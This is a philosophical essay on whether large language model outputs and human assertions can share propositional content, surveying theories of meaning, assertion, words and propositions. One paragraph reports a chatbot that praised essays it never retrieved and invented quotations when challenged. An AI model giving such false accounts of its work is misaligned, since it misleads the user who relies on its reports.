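# Whether AI outputs and human assertions can share propositional content

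## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and many of its sentences have exactly the same wording as sentences people write. Philosophers of language disagree about whether the matching sentences also say the same thing. In a related dispute, philosophers of mind disagree about whether any state inside a model could be the same belief that a person has. Both disputes draw on theories of meaning, reference, assertion and belief that philosophers developed for human speakers, and more recently on experiments that examine the models' internal workings.

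A tour guide, Ana, tells her group, "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." At about the same time, somebody asks a chatbot about the tower, and its language model outputs the same sentence. Physically, the two events have little in common. Ana's is a second or two of speech, while the model's is text on a screen, produced by a large amount of computation in a data centre. Unlike the model, Ana has stood under the tower many times. Still, most people would readily report that both of them said where the tower is.

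### Four questions

Someone who asks whether a chatbot "really means" what it prints could be asking any of these:

- Does the printed sentence mean anything at all?
- Does it mean what Ana's sentence means?
- Does the model assert that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, which is to say, put it forward as true and answer for it?
- Does the model believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris?

In ordinary human cases, meaning, assertion and belief can occur separately. A pupil who reads Ana's sentence aloud from a worksheet produces a sentence with the same meaning as hers but asserts nothing. A liar asserts what he does not believe, and Ana still believes that the tower is in Paris while she is asleep. Two meaningful sentences can also be identical in form but differ in meaning. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) gives the example "There is something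 in the boot", which is about footwear in Canadian English and can be about the back of a car in British English.

So a "yes" to one question does not imply a "yes" to the next. Stone and Stojnić (2026) rely on this in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* when they discuss the sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain", which Anthropic's chatbot Claude printed. They argue that the string is a genuine English sentence with its ordinary meaning, and that it is true. They set aside the harder question of whether Claude itself means that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and their argument about the sentence does not depend on the answer.

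Opinion is divided on whether chatbots can make assertions. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) use the name "Thesis of Chatbot Assertion" for the claim that they can and that some of their present output qualifies. They take the thesis seriously, find the objections to it weighty, and propose a middle category of "proto-assertion", modeled on how assertion develops in children. One objection connects assertion with belief. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) traces it to the philosopher Bernard Williams, who held that asserting involves deciding to say something that does or does not mirror what one believes. If he is right, a system that can neither decide nor believe cannot assert, however good its sentences are.

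Belief needs the most care, because it is easy to attribute to models too quickly. *Are language models rational?* (2024) rejects as too simple the argument that models know what the capital of France is because they answer the question correctly, and so have beliefs because knowledge is a kind of belief. Even if a model has internal states that represent the world, those states may not be beliefs, since minds contain other representations as well. Ana can picture the Eiffel Tower in London for fun without making a mistake, but she would be making one if she believed it was there. A belief that is not true is defective for that reason alone, so anyone who argues that models have beliefs has to find states in them to which this standard applies.

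### Vehicle, content, proposition and force

A vehicle is the physical or computational item that carries a content. Ana's vehicle is sound, and the model's is a row of lit pixels. The content is what the vehicle represents as true, in this case that a certain tower stands in a certain city. On one common view, beliefs have vehicles too: some pattern of activity in Ana's brain carries the content of her belief, and if the model has a belief about the tower, some pattern of numbers carries its content.

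A vehicle by itself does little to settle its content. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that expressions are in themselves just strings of sound, rows of characters or gestures, which a community could interpret in endlessly many ways. The "boot" sentence has one form but two contents. When Ana's French colleague says "La tour Eiffel est à Paris", the words differ from Ana's but the content, on any usual view, is the same. The perfect match between Ana's words and the model's is therefore weaker evidence of shared content than it looks. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) separates outputs from content in its formal notation. Model outputs form one collection, and propositions about possible worlds (complete ways things could be) form another. No one can ask whether an output is true until someone has mapped it to a proposition.

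A proposition is content that can be true or false, that different sentences can express and that different thinkers can believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* (2005) defines propositions as the sharable objects of attitudes such as belief and doubt, and the primary bearers of truth and falsity. This excludes individual utterances, since nobody else could have made Ana's particular remark, though anybody can say what she said. It is a further question whether propositions exist and, if so, what sort of thing they are. The same entry records the well-known caution that although two red things have redness in common, it does not follow that redness is an extra object to which both are related. Likewise, two sentences might agree in meaning without there being a third thing that both express. The question about Ana and the model remains whether or not propositions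 exist, and talk of propositions is the convenient way to put it.

Force is what a speaker does with a content. Ana can assert that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, ask whether it is, or merely suppose that it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* credits the point to Gottlob Frege, who noticed that someone who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" has not asserted that it is raining. The words "it is raining" have their usual content in that sentence, but the speaker may or may not believe that it is raining. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce likewise observed that a proposition stays the same whether one affirms, denies, doubts or asks about it. The distinction often matters with language models. A user may ask for a guide's line in a play, a translation exercise, or a list of clichés about France, and the sentence about the tower may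 appear in all three. Someone who thinks that chatbots make assertions need not think that they are asserting the sentence in these cases.

*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether models register force when they interpret others, using a puzzle from G. E. Moore. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, since it often rains without our knowing, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that people who assert something represent themselves as believing it, so the second clause takes back what the speaker conveyed by asserting the first. If so, the oddness comes from the act of asserting, and it should vanish when a speaker only reads the first clause aloud from a page and then adds the second as a comment.

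Zheng and colleagues gave twelve models sentences of this form, made from 200 propositions, and asked whether what a speaker called Robin says makes sense. In one condition, Robin asserts the whole sentence. In the other, she reads "The side gate is closed" from her worksheet, as her teacher asked, and adds "but I don't believe that". The reading condition raised the share of "yes" answers by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned step by step first, and by 40 when they did not. For an ordinary coherent sentence, the same change raised the share by only 6 points with step-by-step reasoning and 15 without it. This suggests that most of the models do respond to the difference between asserting and reciting.

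It is less clear how the models do this. Each model's answers as a listener conflicted with its answers as a speaker. The models accepted that someone might say the odd sentence in situations where their own answers as speakers ruled it out. Their written reasoning also treated the puzzle as a known one, and Claude Haiku 5.5 and the Qwen models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning traces. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers. In any case, the experiment concerns how models classify Robin's act, and a system could do that very well and still assert nothing when it prints a sentence of its own.

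### Why anyone wants shared content

If Luis believes everything a chatbot told him, and the chatbot told him that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, then Luis believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a human version of this inference, in which Charles believes everything Thomas said, and explains its validity by its form: for every x, if Thomas said x, Charles believes x; Thomas said A; so Charles believes A. This explanation works only if one party can say, and another believe, the same thing, A. The chatbot version therefore requires a content that the model's output and Luis's belief share.

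Disagreement, translation and learning from testimony depend on the same assumption. If another chatbot prints "The Eiffel Tower is in London" and Ana says that this is false, she disagrees with the output only if she is denying its content. Translating a chatbot's answer into French means finding a French sentence with the same content. Learning from testimony requires the hearer to come to believe what the source said. Stone and Stojnić cite the journalist Ezra Klein, who asked GPT-5 to find a camp for his children on two odd days. It listed almost a dozen real camps, and he enrolled his children in one. Klein treated the names in the output as names of actual camps and the descriptions as true of them.

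Complaints about chatbots also depend on their outputs having content. In 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised pieces it had never retrieved, and when she challenged it, it quoted lines that were not in them. AI researchers call such output "hallucination". Stone and Stojnić argue that this label makes sense only if the output expresses something that could have been true, since a string without content cannot be a misquotation.

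The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors describe model output as text that readers are disposed to interpret as meaningful. A sceptic can follow them and reword every complaint about false output as a complaint that the text tends to give its readers false beliefs. Stone and Stojnić find this rewording cumbersome and worry that, if pressed, it would make human meaning a mere projection by the audience too. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from outputs that have no meaning. This does not seem absurd, since a forester learns a tree's age from its rings, though the rings are not a sentence about age. The everyday practice of trusting and correcting chatbots is a good reason to look for shared content, but it doesn't prove that the content is there.

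### How a language model produces a sentence

Most arguments about models appeal at some point to how the models work. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe this roughly as follows.

1. The program cuts the user's question into text tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each one into a list of numbers.
2. The list passes through many layers of a neural network. At each layer the network updates the numbers for each text token in the light of the surrounding text, so that in "The student chose the class because it was easy" the numbers for "it" come to reflect its link to "class". These temporary numbers are the model's activations. The stored numbers that govern the calculation are its weights.
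3. At the end the network gives every text token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). After "The Eiffel Tower is in", nearly all of the probability might go to "Paris".
4. The program picks a text token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities (this is sampling), adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again for the one after.

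The weights come from training. In pretraining, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts them so that the network better predicts the next token in a body of text, often trillions of words long. The resulting model can plausibly continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good conversation, and after that on human rankings of its answers, so that it favours answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. They also train many recent models to write out reasoning before replying.

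Older programs that wrote text worked quite differently. A system that writes weather reports starts from weather data, and its engineers built it to put those data into words, so the meaning of "Rain by noon" clearly comes from their design. Stone and Stojnić point out that chatbots generally have no such data to express, and that no designer decided which fact a given sentence should convey. The rankings reward whole texts for how well they suit the conversation, and they are not guaranteed to consistently favour texts that express a given proposition.

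We need experiments to find out what a trained network does inside, because we can't infer it from what training rewarded. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model "only" predicts words because it was trained to predict them.

Two technical details complicate the comparison with Ana. Text tokens do not correspond exactly to words, so even the claim that the model and Ana produced the same words can be disputed. And one set of weights can serve many conversations at once, each a separate running copy with its own activations, whereas there is only one Ana. Anyone who says that "the model" believes something must therefore specify which of these they mean. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that people who chat with a model deal with a "quasi-agent" that has quasi-beliefs, and that this quasi-agent is a virtual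 entity tied to the memory of a single conversation, not the abstract model or the hardware.

### The positions

Five views of the model's sentence about the tower are in play:

- It has the same content as Ana's, which is how things seem according to Mahant, in a review of *Making AI Intelligible*, a book by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever that sets out to explain how this could be so.
- It has merely similar content, because the model connects "Paris" with "France", "city" and the rest in much the way that Ana does, though not exactly.
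- It has only borrowed content, which it owes to the human language it came from; Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, defends the idea that outputs are meaningful through this dependence, whatever is or is not in the model's "mind".
- It has no content, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye maintain.
- Its content is alien, something humans do not or cannot express, a possibility that *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) leaves room for by treating human cognition as only a partial measure of what can be represented.

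Some of these views are compatible. A sentence could have the same content as Ana's assertion by borrowing it, since "borrowed" describes where content comes from and "same" describes which content it is. The alien view is more plausible for a model's internal states than for its English sentences, and someone could hold it about the states while accepting that the printed sentence has the same content as Ana's assertion.

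Stone and Stojnić reduce the dispute over whether chatbot output has content to three claims that cannot all be true: chatbot talk is meaningful; talk is meaningful only if the speaker has communicative intentions; chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept both claims about intentions and deny that the output is meaningful. Cappelen and Dever, in later work that Millière and Buckner discuss, attribute beliefs and intentions to models because of what the models do, such as answering questions. Stone and Stojnić deny that meaningful talk requires communicative intentions, whether the speaker is a chatbot or Ana.

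## Distinct events and shared types

One argument would rule out shared content without any theory of meaning. It starts from the undisputed fact that Ana's remark and the model's output are two events:

1. Each output is a distinct event, which happens once.
2. The content of an output belongs to that event.
3. So no other event, human or artificial, has that content.

The phrase "belongs to" is ambiguous in this argument. If Ana's suitcase weighs 12 kilograms, that weight belongs to her suitcase in the sense that the suitcase has it, and her colleague's suitcase can weigh 12 kilograms too. If content belongs to an output in this way, the second premise is true but the conclusion does not follow, because distinct particular events can have features in common. The sound waves that left Ana's mouth belong to her remark in a stricter sense, because no other remark could consist of them. If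 content belonged to an output in that sense, the conclusion would follow, but accepting the second premise would require already assuming that no two events can share a content, which is the point at issue.

The argument also proves too much. Ana's remarks on Monday and Tuesday are distinct events too, so by the same reasoning she could not say the same thing on both days. Her colleague could not repeat what she said, and she could not take it back the next morning. If someone accepts all this and holds that, strictly speaking, nobody ever says the same thing twice, that conclusion applies to people as much as to the model. Someone else might reply that Ana and her colleague share something the model lacks, such as a body, an upbringing among speakers of a language, or the intention to inform. Those could be good reasons to deny that the model shares their content, but they don't depend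 on the remarks being distinct events.

### Which type the events share

Two remarks that have something in common are instances of the same type. C. S. Peirce introduced the distinction between types and their instances in 1906 with the example of the word "the", which occurs about twenty times on an ordinary page although English has only one such word. People mix up the two ways of counting. In *Words*, Kaplan (1990) disagrees with the logician W. V. Quine, who wrote that the name "Boston" contains six letters. Kaplan counts five, because "o" occurs twice.

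Two events can belong to the same type at one level and to different types at another. The lowest level consists of string types, which are sequences of characters, and sound types. Ana spoke and the model printed, so their sentences share neither. They do share words, the second level, because we count speech and writing as two forms of the same words. The third level is sentence meaning, which the conventions of a language give a sentence on every occasion of its use. The fourth is what is said, which is the content of the sentence on a particular occasion. "I was here yesterday" has a single sentence meaning, but Ana and Luis say different things with it because each is speaking about themselves.

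The table compares pairs of events at each level. The last column assumes, for the sake of argument, that a model's outputs have content.

| Pair of events | String | Words | Sentence meaning | What is said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model answers the same prompt twice with "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" | same | same | same | same |
| Two running copies print "You asked me about Paris" to two users | same | same | same | different |
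| Two samples: "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "Paris is where the Eiffel Tower stands" | different | partly the same | nearly the same | same, on most views |
| "Luis is at the bank", about a river and about money | same | disputed | different | different |
| The model prints the sentence about the tower, and ants trace it in sand | same | disputed | disputed | the ants say nothing |

If the program always picks the most probable token, a second run of the same prompt will normally produce the same text through a new set of activations. Ana can likewise give the same answer on two different days. But identical text does not guarantee identical content. Suppose the program prints "The tower is open today" on Monday, when the tower is open, and again on Tuesday, when a strike has closed it. The first output is true and the second is false, so on the usual view they differ in content.

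Similarly, two running copies can express the same content with the sentence about the tower, because it does not refer to a particular conversation. The content of "You asked me about Paris" varies between conversations, since "you" refers to whichever user is reading. Whether the copies count as one potential believer or two does not affect whether they share content, because two people can say the same thing, as can one person on two occasions.

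When a chatbot samples at random, it may word the same answer differently each time. A user who complains that it "told me three times that the tower is in Paris" is counting how often it gave that answer, regardless of wording. The same word can also have different contents, as "bank" does when it means the side of a river or a place that holds money. A model's vocabulary typically has one entry for "bank", so any difference between the two meanings must come from how the surrounding text changes the activations.

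Suppose that ants foraging on a beach happen to leave a trail in the shape of the model's sentence. No ant has said where the tower is, and a sceptic might think that the model hasn't either. But the model's output depends on how people have used the city's name, and the ants' trail does not. If people had gone on calling the city "Lutetia", its Roman name, the ants could have left the same trail, but a model that had learned from the texts of that world would have printed "Lutetia". Philosophers were arguing about whether this sort of dependence turns marks into words well before large language models existed.

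### When two inscriptions are the same word

Kaplan rejects the "orthographic" conception of a word, on which a word is a string of letters and its inscriptions are instances of that string. On his own "common currency" conception, somebody creates a word, other people pass it on, and it changes along the way. Utterances and inscriptions are stages of the word, much as childhood is a stage of a person. On this view, "color" and "colour" are one word with two spellings, while "base" meaning "bottom" and "base" meaning "low" are two words that look and sound alike.

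Kaplan argues that a speaker's intention determines whether the word he utters is the same word he heard, and that resemblance is only evidence of sameness. He imagines an experiment in which a subject hears a name, such as "Rudolf", counts to five and repeats it for a reward of a dollar. The subject may have a squeaky voice or a hearing defect, so that what he utters sounds nothing like what he heard, and we would still say that he was repeating the name. Kaplan then imagines a wealthy prankster who ignores the names and recites a list of his own. Even if the prankster's sounds happen to match the names as well as another subject's do, he is not repeating them.

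Hawthorne and Lepore (2011), in *On Words*, think that Kaplan gives too much weight to both repetition and intention. Speakers hardly ever have a particular earlier utterance in mind, and someone can learn the word "baby" from a description of its spelling and meaning without having met an instance of it. (Kaplan told them that he had never meant to require a particular earlier utterance each time.) Intention is not enough either, since a man who means to say "dog" but merely grunts has not said the word. They add a condition of tolerance, by which an utterance counts as an instance of a word only if it meets the standards of the relevant community, usually the local one. Stojnić (2022), in *Just Words*, notes that the two ideas can be combined, so that perhaps an intention suffices if the speaker makes it manifest in an appropriate way.

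Hawthorne and Lepore also disagree with Kaplan about what a word is. They treat it as an abstract object that need not have a fixed shape, just as an animal can belong to its species because of its ancestry rather than its looks. On their view, a word can exist before anyone has uttered it. English has a rule for adding "anti-", so "anti-anti-missile" and longer words of the same kind are already available. If a model were the first to print one of them, it would be using a word that already existed, whereas Kaplan holds that a word does not exist until somebody creates it.

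Cappelen (1999), in *Intentions in Words*, denies that a mark must be produced intentionally to be a word. One argument for this view uses the case of two indistinguishable marks, "plant" and "plant", one written on purpose and the other formed by accident. It would be odd to say that only one of them is a word, especially as someone could use either to express the same meaning. Epstein, in *Grounds, Convention, and the Metaphysics of Linguistic Tokens*, describes Cappelen as basing the identity of expressions on convention. Hawthorne and Lepore agree with Cappelen that intentions matter less than Kaplan thought, but object that he takes the relation between shape and word to be the same in every context, when in some other period "god" could be a correct way to write "dog". Miller, in *Words Without Intentions*, offers another counterexample, in which a speaker successfully utters a word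 without intending to produce that specific word.

It is not immediately clear how Kaplan's theory applies to the "Paris" that a model prints. He says that he has not worked out how to treat words that pass through electronic media. He also leaves open what has to happen between hearing a word and repeating it, except that the explanation should be in psychological or "software" terms rather than in terms of circuitry. The model differs from the prankster because what it prints depends on what it has received. But Kaplan describes the link between input and output as a matter of intention, so if models have no intentions, applying his theory to them requires finding something in the network that plays the same role. As Hawthorne and Lepore remark, most people cannot point to the inscription from which they got "Paris", so the model's inability to do so is no objection.

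Kaplan's account also suggests that a model could fail to say anything when it uses a name. A speaker who knows of two men called John may store their names as one. Kaplan is inclined to think that when this speaker says "John", he says nothing, because there is no fact about which name he used. "Paris" is the name of a capital, a town in Texas and a Trojan prince, and on Kaplan's view these are different words. If a network stored them as one, its "Paris" would have the same defect. A model's ability to answer questions about all three without confusing them is some evidence that it has kept the words separate.

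If Cappelen is right, the model's "Paris" needs only the right form under the conventions of English to be our word, and the ants' "PARIS" presumably has that too. The philosopher Ruth Millikan, whom Hawthorne and Lepore cite, takes a position between Cappelen's and Kaplan's. She holds that a parrot that mimics "hello" produces the English word, but a Martian who by historical accident makes the sounds of "Il pleut" does not produce the French words, even if he means exactly what a French speaker would mean. By this standard, the model's "Paris" is our word and the ants' is not, because only the model's comes from earlier uses of the word. I think this is the most plausible of the three views.

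Even so, two speakers can produce the same word without sharing its content. In *Understanding Mixed Quotation*, McCullagh (2007) discusses a report that quotes only part of a remark: "Nicola said that Alice is a 'philtosopher'". On the analysis by Cappelen and Ernie Lepore that he examines, this report is true only if Nicola's utterance matches the reporter's in content and contains the quoted word. Someone could meet the second condition without the first, as an actor or a parrot does.

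### Agreement without a shared object

So far "the same content" has sounded like the name of something that two events have in common. Davidson (1968), in *On Saying That*, tries to do without such a thing. He analyses "Galileo said that the earth moves" as two utterances, "Galileo said that" and "The earth moves", where the word "that" points to the utterance which follows. The first is true on this condition:

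∃x (Galileo's utterance x and my next utterance make us samesayers)

A report of what Galileo said is true if he produced an utterance that matches the reporter's in content. He spoke Italian, so the wording differs. Similarly, if Luis reports that the chatbot said that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, he produces a sentence about the tower, and his report is true if some output of the chatbot matches that sentence in content. This account involves the output, Luis's utterance and a relation between them, but no proposition that both express.

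The match concerns content, not force. In Davidson's example "Jones asserted that Entebbe is equatorial", Jones must have made an assertion, but the reporter's own words about Entebbe need not be one. Luis's sentence and the chatbot's output could therefore match in content even if the chatbot asserts nothing. Whether Luis may then use the word "said" depends, as Davidson notes, on how far we take saying something to involve asserting it.

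Davidson avoids treating meanings as objects because questions about meaning do not always have sharp answers. In his example, a man tells him, "There's a hippopotamus in the refrigerator." When questioned, the man adds that it is roundish, has a wrinkled skin and costs a dime, and that he squeezes two or three for breakfast. By the end he is clearly talking about an orange. But at some earlier point no one could have decided, even in principle, whether he had strange beliefs about hippopotami or used the word differently. Davidson thinks there should always have been an answer if the man's word "hippopotamus" simply had one object as its meaning.

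Agreement requires transitivity, which samesaying may lack. If Ana and the chatbot said the same thing, and the chatbot and Luis said the same thing, then Ana and Luis must have said the same thing. This follows from the logic of identity if all three expressed a single proposition. It does not follow if they are only samesayers, and Davidson's own view of translation makes it doubtful. He holds that if there is one correct way to report a remark, there are others that use sentences with different meanings. Two people could then each be samesayers with the chatbot but not with each other. Fixing a single scheme of translation for everyone involved would solve this, though agreement would then be relative to the scheme. For a sentence as plain as the one about the tower, any sensible scheme would give the same result.

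People also infer that what the chatbot said is true if it said that the tower is in Paris and the tower is in Paris. *The Paratactic Analysis of Indirect Discourse* contends that an account of reported speech should support such inferences. To support them, Davidson has to add the principle that utterances which match in content are either both true or both false, but few people would object to that. Belief is more difficult, because if Luis silently believes what the chatbot told him, he has produced no utterance for the output to match. Davidson hoped to extend his analysis to belief, but he would need to explain how a state of mind can match a sentence.

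In *Attitudinal Objects*, Moltmann (2019) rejects both abstract propositions and the proposal to replace them with types of mental act. On her view, we agree about claims, beliefs, decisions and the like, which she calls attitudinal objects. Each is a particular that depends on the person whose claim or belief it is. She distinguishes a claim from the act of making it because only the claim can be true, just as John can break his promise but not his act of promising. Moltmann traces the idea to Kazimierz Twardowski, who in 1911 distinguished acts of thinking and judging from their products.

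Someone who holds this view can accept much of the argument from distinctness. Ana's claim is hers alone, and any claim the model makes is a different one. Yet two claims can be exactly alike in content, and that is what people usually mean when they say that John's belief is the same as Mary's. People can also refer to a kind of belief, as in "The belief that god exists is widespread". Moltmann allows that a kind may be nothing more than its many possible and actual instances. Exact likeness is also transitive, as agreement requires, while mere close likeness is not. If Ana's claim is exactly like the chatbot's in content, and the chatbot's is exactly like Luis's, then Ana's is exactly like Luis's.

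Moltmann's account works less well when one party speaks and the other only believes. She holds that two attitudinal objects can be "the same" only if they are of the same sort and have the same force, so a hope is never the same as a claim. She therefore marks the sentence "John said what Mary believes, namely that it will rain" as unacceptable. But Luis's belief is supposed to be exactly what the chatbot said, and ordinary English seems to allow such sentences, since people readily say that someone "said what everyone was thinking".

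Moltmann's theory of that-clauses offers a way around this problem. In "Luis believes that the tower is in Paris", the clause describes Luis's belief by its truth conditions rather than naming an object that he believes, and the same clause can describe a claim. A clause applies to a belief or claim if three conditions hold. First, every situation that makes the belief or claim true is part of one that makes the clause true. Second, every situation that makes the clause true contains one that makes the belief or claim true. Third, whatever makes the clause false also makes the belief or claim false. Luis's belief and the chatbot's claim can both meet these conditions without being "the same" in her strict sense. Meeting them may not guarantee an exact match, however, because she allows a clause to leave an attitude's conditions partly unspecified, as it often does with desires.

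Both proposals have trouble accounting for truths that nobody has ever stated or believed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Propositions* raises the general worry that propositions seem to have properties which nothing dependent on minds could have. Agreement does not need such truths, because it takes two parties who have each said or thought something. But if the chatbot has no mind, then on Moltmann's view it makes no claims and has nothing for Ana's claim to match. Its sentence could still have the same meaning as hers, since for Moltmann a sentence expresses a property that claims and beliefs can have. Luis could form a belief with that property after reading the chatbot's sentence.

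## What propositions are and when two of them are the same

Many philosophers accept that Ana's remark, the model's output and Luis's belief can have a single proposition in common, although Davidson and Moltmann try to do without one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* (1997), philosophers who accept propositions mostly agree on the roles they play, but much less on what sort of thing could play them. Each theory of propositions has its own test of when two are the same, so whether Ana and the model express the same one can depend on which theory is right.

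Three pairs of sentences show where the theories differ:

- "Hesperus is visible" and "Phosphorus is visible", said at the same moment. Both names refer to the planet Venus, "Hesperus" as the evening star and "Phosphorus" as the morning star.
- "1 + 1 = 2" and "There is no greatest natural number". Both are true, and neither could have been false.
- "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "La tour Eiffel est à Paris".

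The first pair, "Hesperus is visible" and "Phosphorus is visible", comes from a puzzle of Frege's. Someone who does not know that Hesperus is Phosphorus can rationally believe that Hesperus is visible and doubt that Phosphorus is. Yet both sentences attribute the same property to the same planet, so it is hard to see how their contents could differ.

### Sets of possible worlds

On the view that Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis made prominent, a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Ana's is

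p = {w : the Eiffel Tower is in Paris in w}

This set includes worlds in which the tower is green and worlds in which Ana became a dentist, but no world in which the tower stands in London. Two sentences express the same proposition if they are true in exactly the same worlds. So to express the same proposition as Ana's sentence, the model's sentence only has to be true in the same worlds, whatever concepts or calculations produced it.

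This makes the view convenient for describing systems that are very unlike us. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that a mouse's map-like representation of places does not seem to be built like a sentence. We can still specify what it represents as the set of worlds in which the places are where the map has them. He thinks that even a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is now 60 degrees, though it may not have beliefs in the ordinary sense. But a theory of propositions does not explain what makes a state about temperature or about the Eiffel Tower.

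Saul Kripke argued that a name refers to the same individual in every possible world. If he is right, the Hesperus and Phosphorus sentences are true in the same worlds and so express the same proposition. The arithmetical sentences also express the same proposition as each other, because each is true in every world.

The main objection to the view is that it treats propositions true in the same worlds as identical. It implies that if a user asks whether 7 × 13 is 91 and the chatbot replies "1 + 1 = 2", the chatbot has expressed the proposition he asked about. Likewise, if it prints "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and there is no greatest natural number", it has expressed exactly what Ana did, since adding a necessary truth does not remove any worlds from the set. The view also implies that anybody who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 believes every theorem of arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of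 Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) uses "hyperintensional" for concepts that distinguish between contents true in the same worlds, and belief certainly looks like one of these.

Stalnaker replied that a person who doubts a theorem lacks information about language. On his view, a pupil learns the contingent fact that the sentence "7 × 13 = 91" expresses a truth. This fact is contingent because the numerals could have meant something else. But a pupil may know what the numerals mean and still need to do the multiplication.

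Another response is to add impossible worlds, including some where 7 × 13 is 92. Scott Soames argued in the 1980s that this creates serious problems of its own, and many consider his attack on the worlds view devastating. Jago, in *Hyperintensional Propositions*, is more optimistic, but he finds that a satisfactory extension relies heavily on things very much like ordered lists of objects and properties. He concludes that the extended view and Bertrand Russell's theory are not really distinct accounts of how propositions represent. If so, the extended view is presumably no easier for a model to satisfy than Russell's.

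### Objects and properties

Russell held that a proposition is made up of the things it is about. Soames and Nathan Salmon developed the best-known modern version, on which Ana's proposition looks like this:

⟨⟨the Eiffel Tower, Paris⟩, being in⟩

The first two items are the tower and the city themselves, not ideas of them. Propositions are the same if they have the same constituents in the same arrangement. The arrangement matters because "Jason loves Patty" and "Patty loves Jason" have the same constituents but express different propositions. By this test, the English and French sentences about the tower express one proposition, and the two arithmetical sentences express different ones. The Hesperus and Phosphorus sentences still express the same proposition, because each name contributes only the planet.

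To express Ana's proposition, the model needs words that refer to the tower and the city and a word for the relation between them, and it must combine these words in the right way. In Chalmers's example of why the combination matters, researchers who find that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a system cannot yet tell whether it represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". But the theory doesn't require the model to identify the tower in any particular way. Ana may think of it as the place where she works, while the model has only processed text about it.

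Many philosophers find it incredible that "Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens" and "Samuel Clemens is Samuel Clemens" express the same proposition, when only one seems informative. Salmon replies that we grasp propositions under guises. Someone can accept a proposition under one guise and reject it under another because he doesn't realise it is the same proposition. If Salmon is right, Frege's puzzle concerns guises rather than contents, and Ana and the model could share a content under very different guises.

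It is also unclear what joins a tower, a city and a relation into a proposition that can be true or false, since a list such as ⟨1, 2, 3⟩ is neither. Jeffrey King answers that people do. On his theory, the proposition that Dara swims is roughly the fact that some language has a sentence that combines a word for Dara with a word for swimming, in a way its speakers interpret as ascribing swimming to Dara. Any one of the English "Dara swims", the German "Dara schwimmt", or "I swim" said by Dara would be enough for this proposition to exist.

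On King's theory, the model's output may express a proposition even if the model does not interpret the sentence's grammar. English speakers already interpret the grammar of "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" in the required way, which may be enough if the output counts as an instance of that sentence. In 2007, King held that any difference in syntax made for a different proposition, so Ana's sentence would have expressed a different proposition from "Paris is where the Eiffel Tower stands" and from many translations. He has since revised the theory so that sentences with quite different syntax can express the same proposition.

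### Senses

Frege's solution was that a proposition, which he called a thought, consists of senses. A sense is a way of presenting something. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" present Venus in different ways, so the sentences containing them express different thoughts. By the usual test, two sentences express different thoughts if someone who understands both could rationally accept one and doubt the other. The arithmetical sentences plainly express different thoughts by this test. A translation expresses the same thought if its words have the same senses as the originals.

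The model must therefore present the tower in the same way that Ana does, which is a much stronger requirement than referring to it. Frege's test is little help in deciding whether it does, because the test compares two sentences for one thinker, and here we have one sentence and two possible thinkers. We could ask whether Luis, who understands both Ana and the chatbot, might accept her sentence but doubt the chatbot's. He might if he suspected that the chatbot was talking about a replica in Las Vegas, but otherwise he has no reason to. This shows that Luis takes the two sentences in the same way, but not whether Ana and the chatbot do.

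The main objection to Frege is that senses may be private. He remarked that one person may think of Aristotle as the pupil of Plato and teacher of Alexander, and another as the teacher of Alexander who was born in Stagira. If these are different senses, the two people express different thoughts with the same sentence, and hardly anyone shares a thought about Aristotle. Frege thought we could tolerate this variation in everyday language as long as the reference stayed the same. A stronger reply is that the sense belongs to the public name, and speakers share it by being members of the community that uses the name. If so, the model needs whatever allows a speaker to use a public word with its public sense, but not Ana's private associations.

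### Types of mental act

King, Soames and Peter Hanks deny that propositions could represent the world independently of minds and languages. Hanks and, in his later work, Soames conclude that propositions are types of act. On this view, anyone who sees an apple as red, or thinks of it as red, predicates redness of it, and the proposition that the apple is red is that type of act. For Soames, believing the proposition also requires something like endorsing the predication. Hanks thinks that predicating already commits the thinker, so he treats force as part of the proposition.

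Two thinkers express the same proposition if their acts are of the same type, but every act belongs to many types. Hanks accepts this and treats each type as a different proposition. One type is predicating eloquence of Hillary Clinton in any way at all. A narrower type is doing so with the name "Clinton", and a still narrower one is doing so with that name while thinking of her as a former first lady. These three propositions are different but true in the same circumstances. So whether the Hesperus and Phosphorus sentences express the same proposition depends on whether the type includes the name or the way of thinking. Likewise, Ana and the model could perform the same type of act under a broad description but different types under a narrow one.

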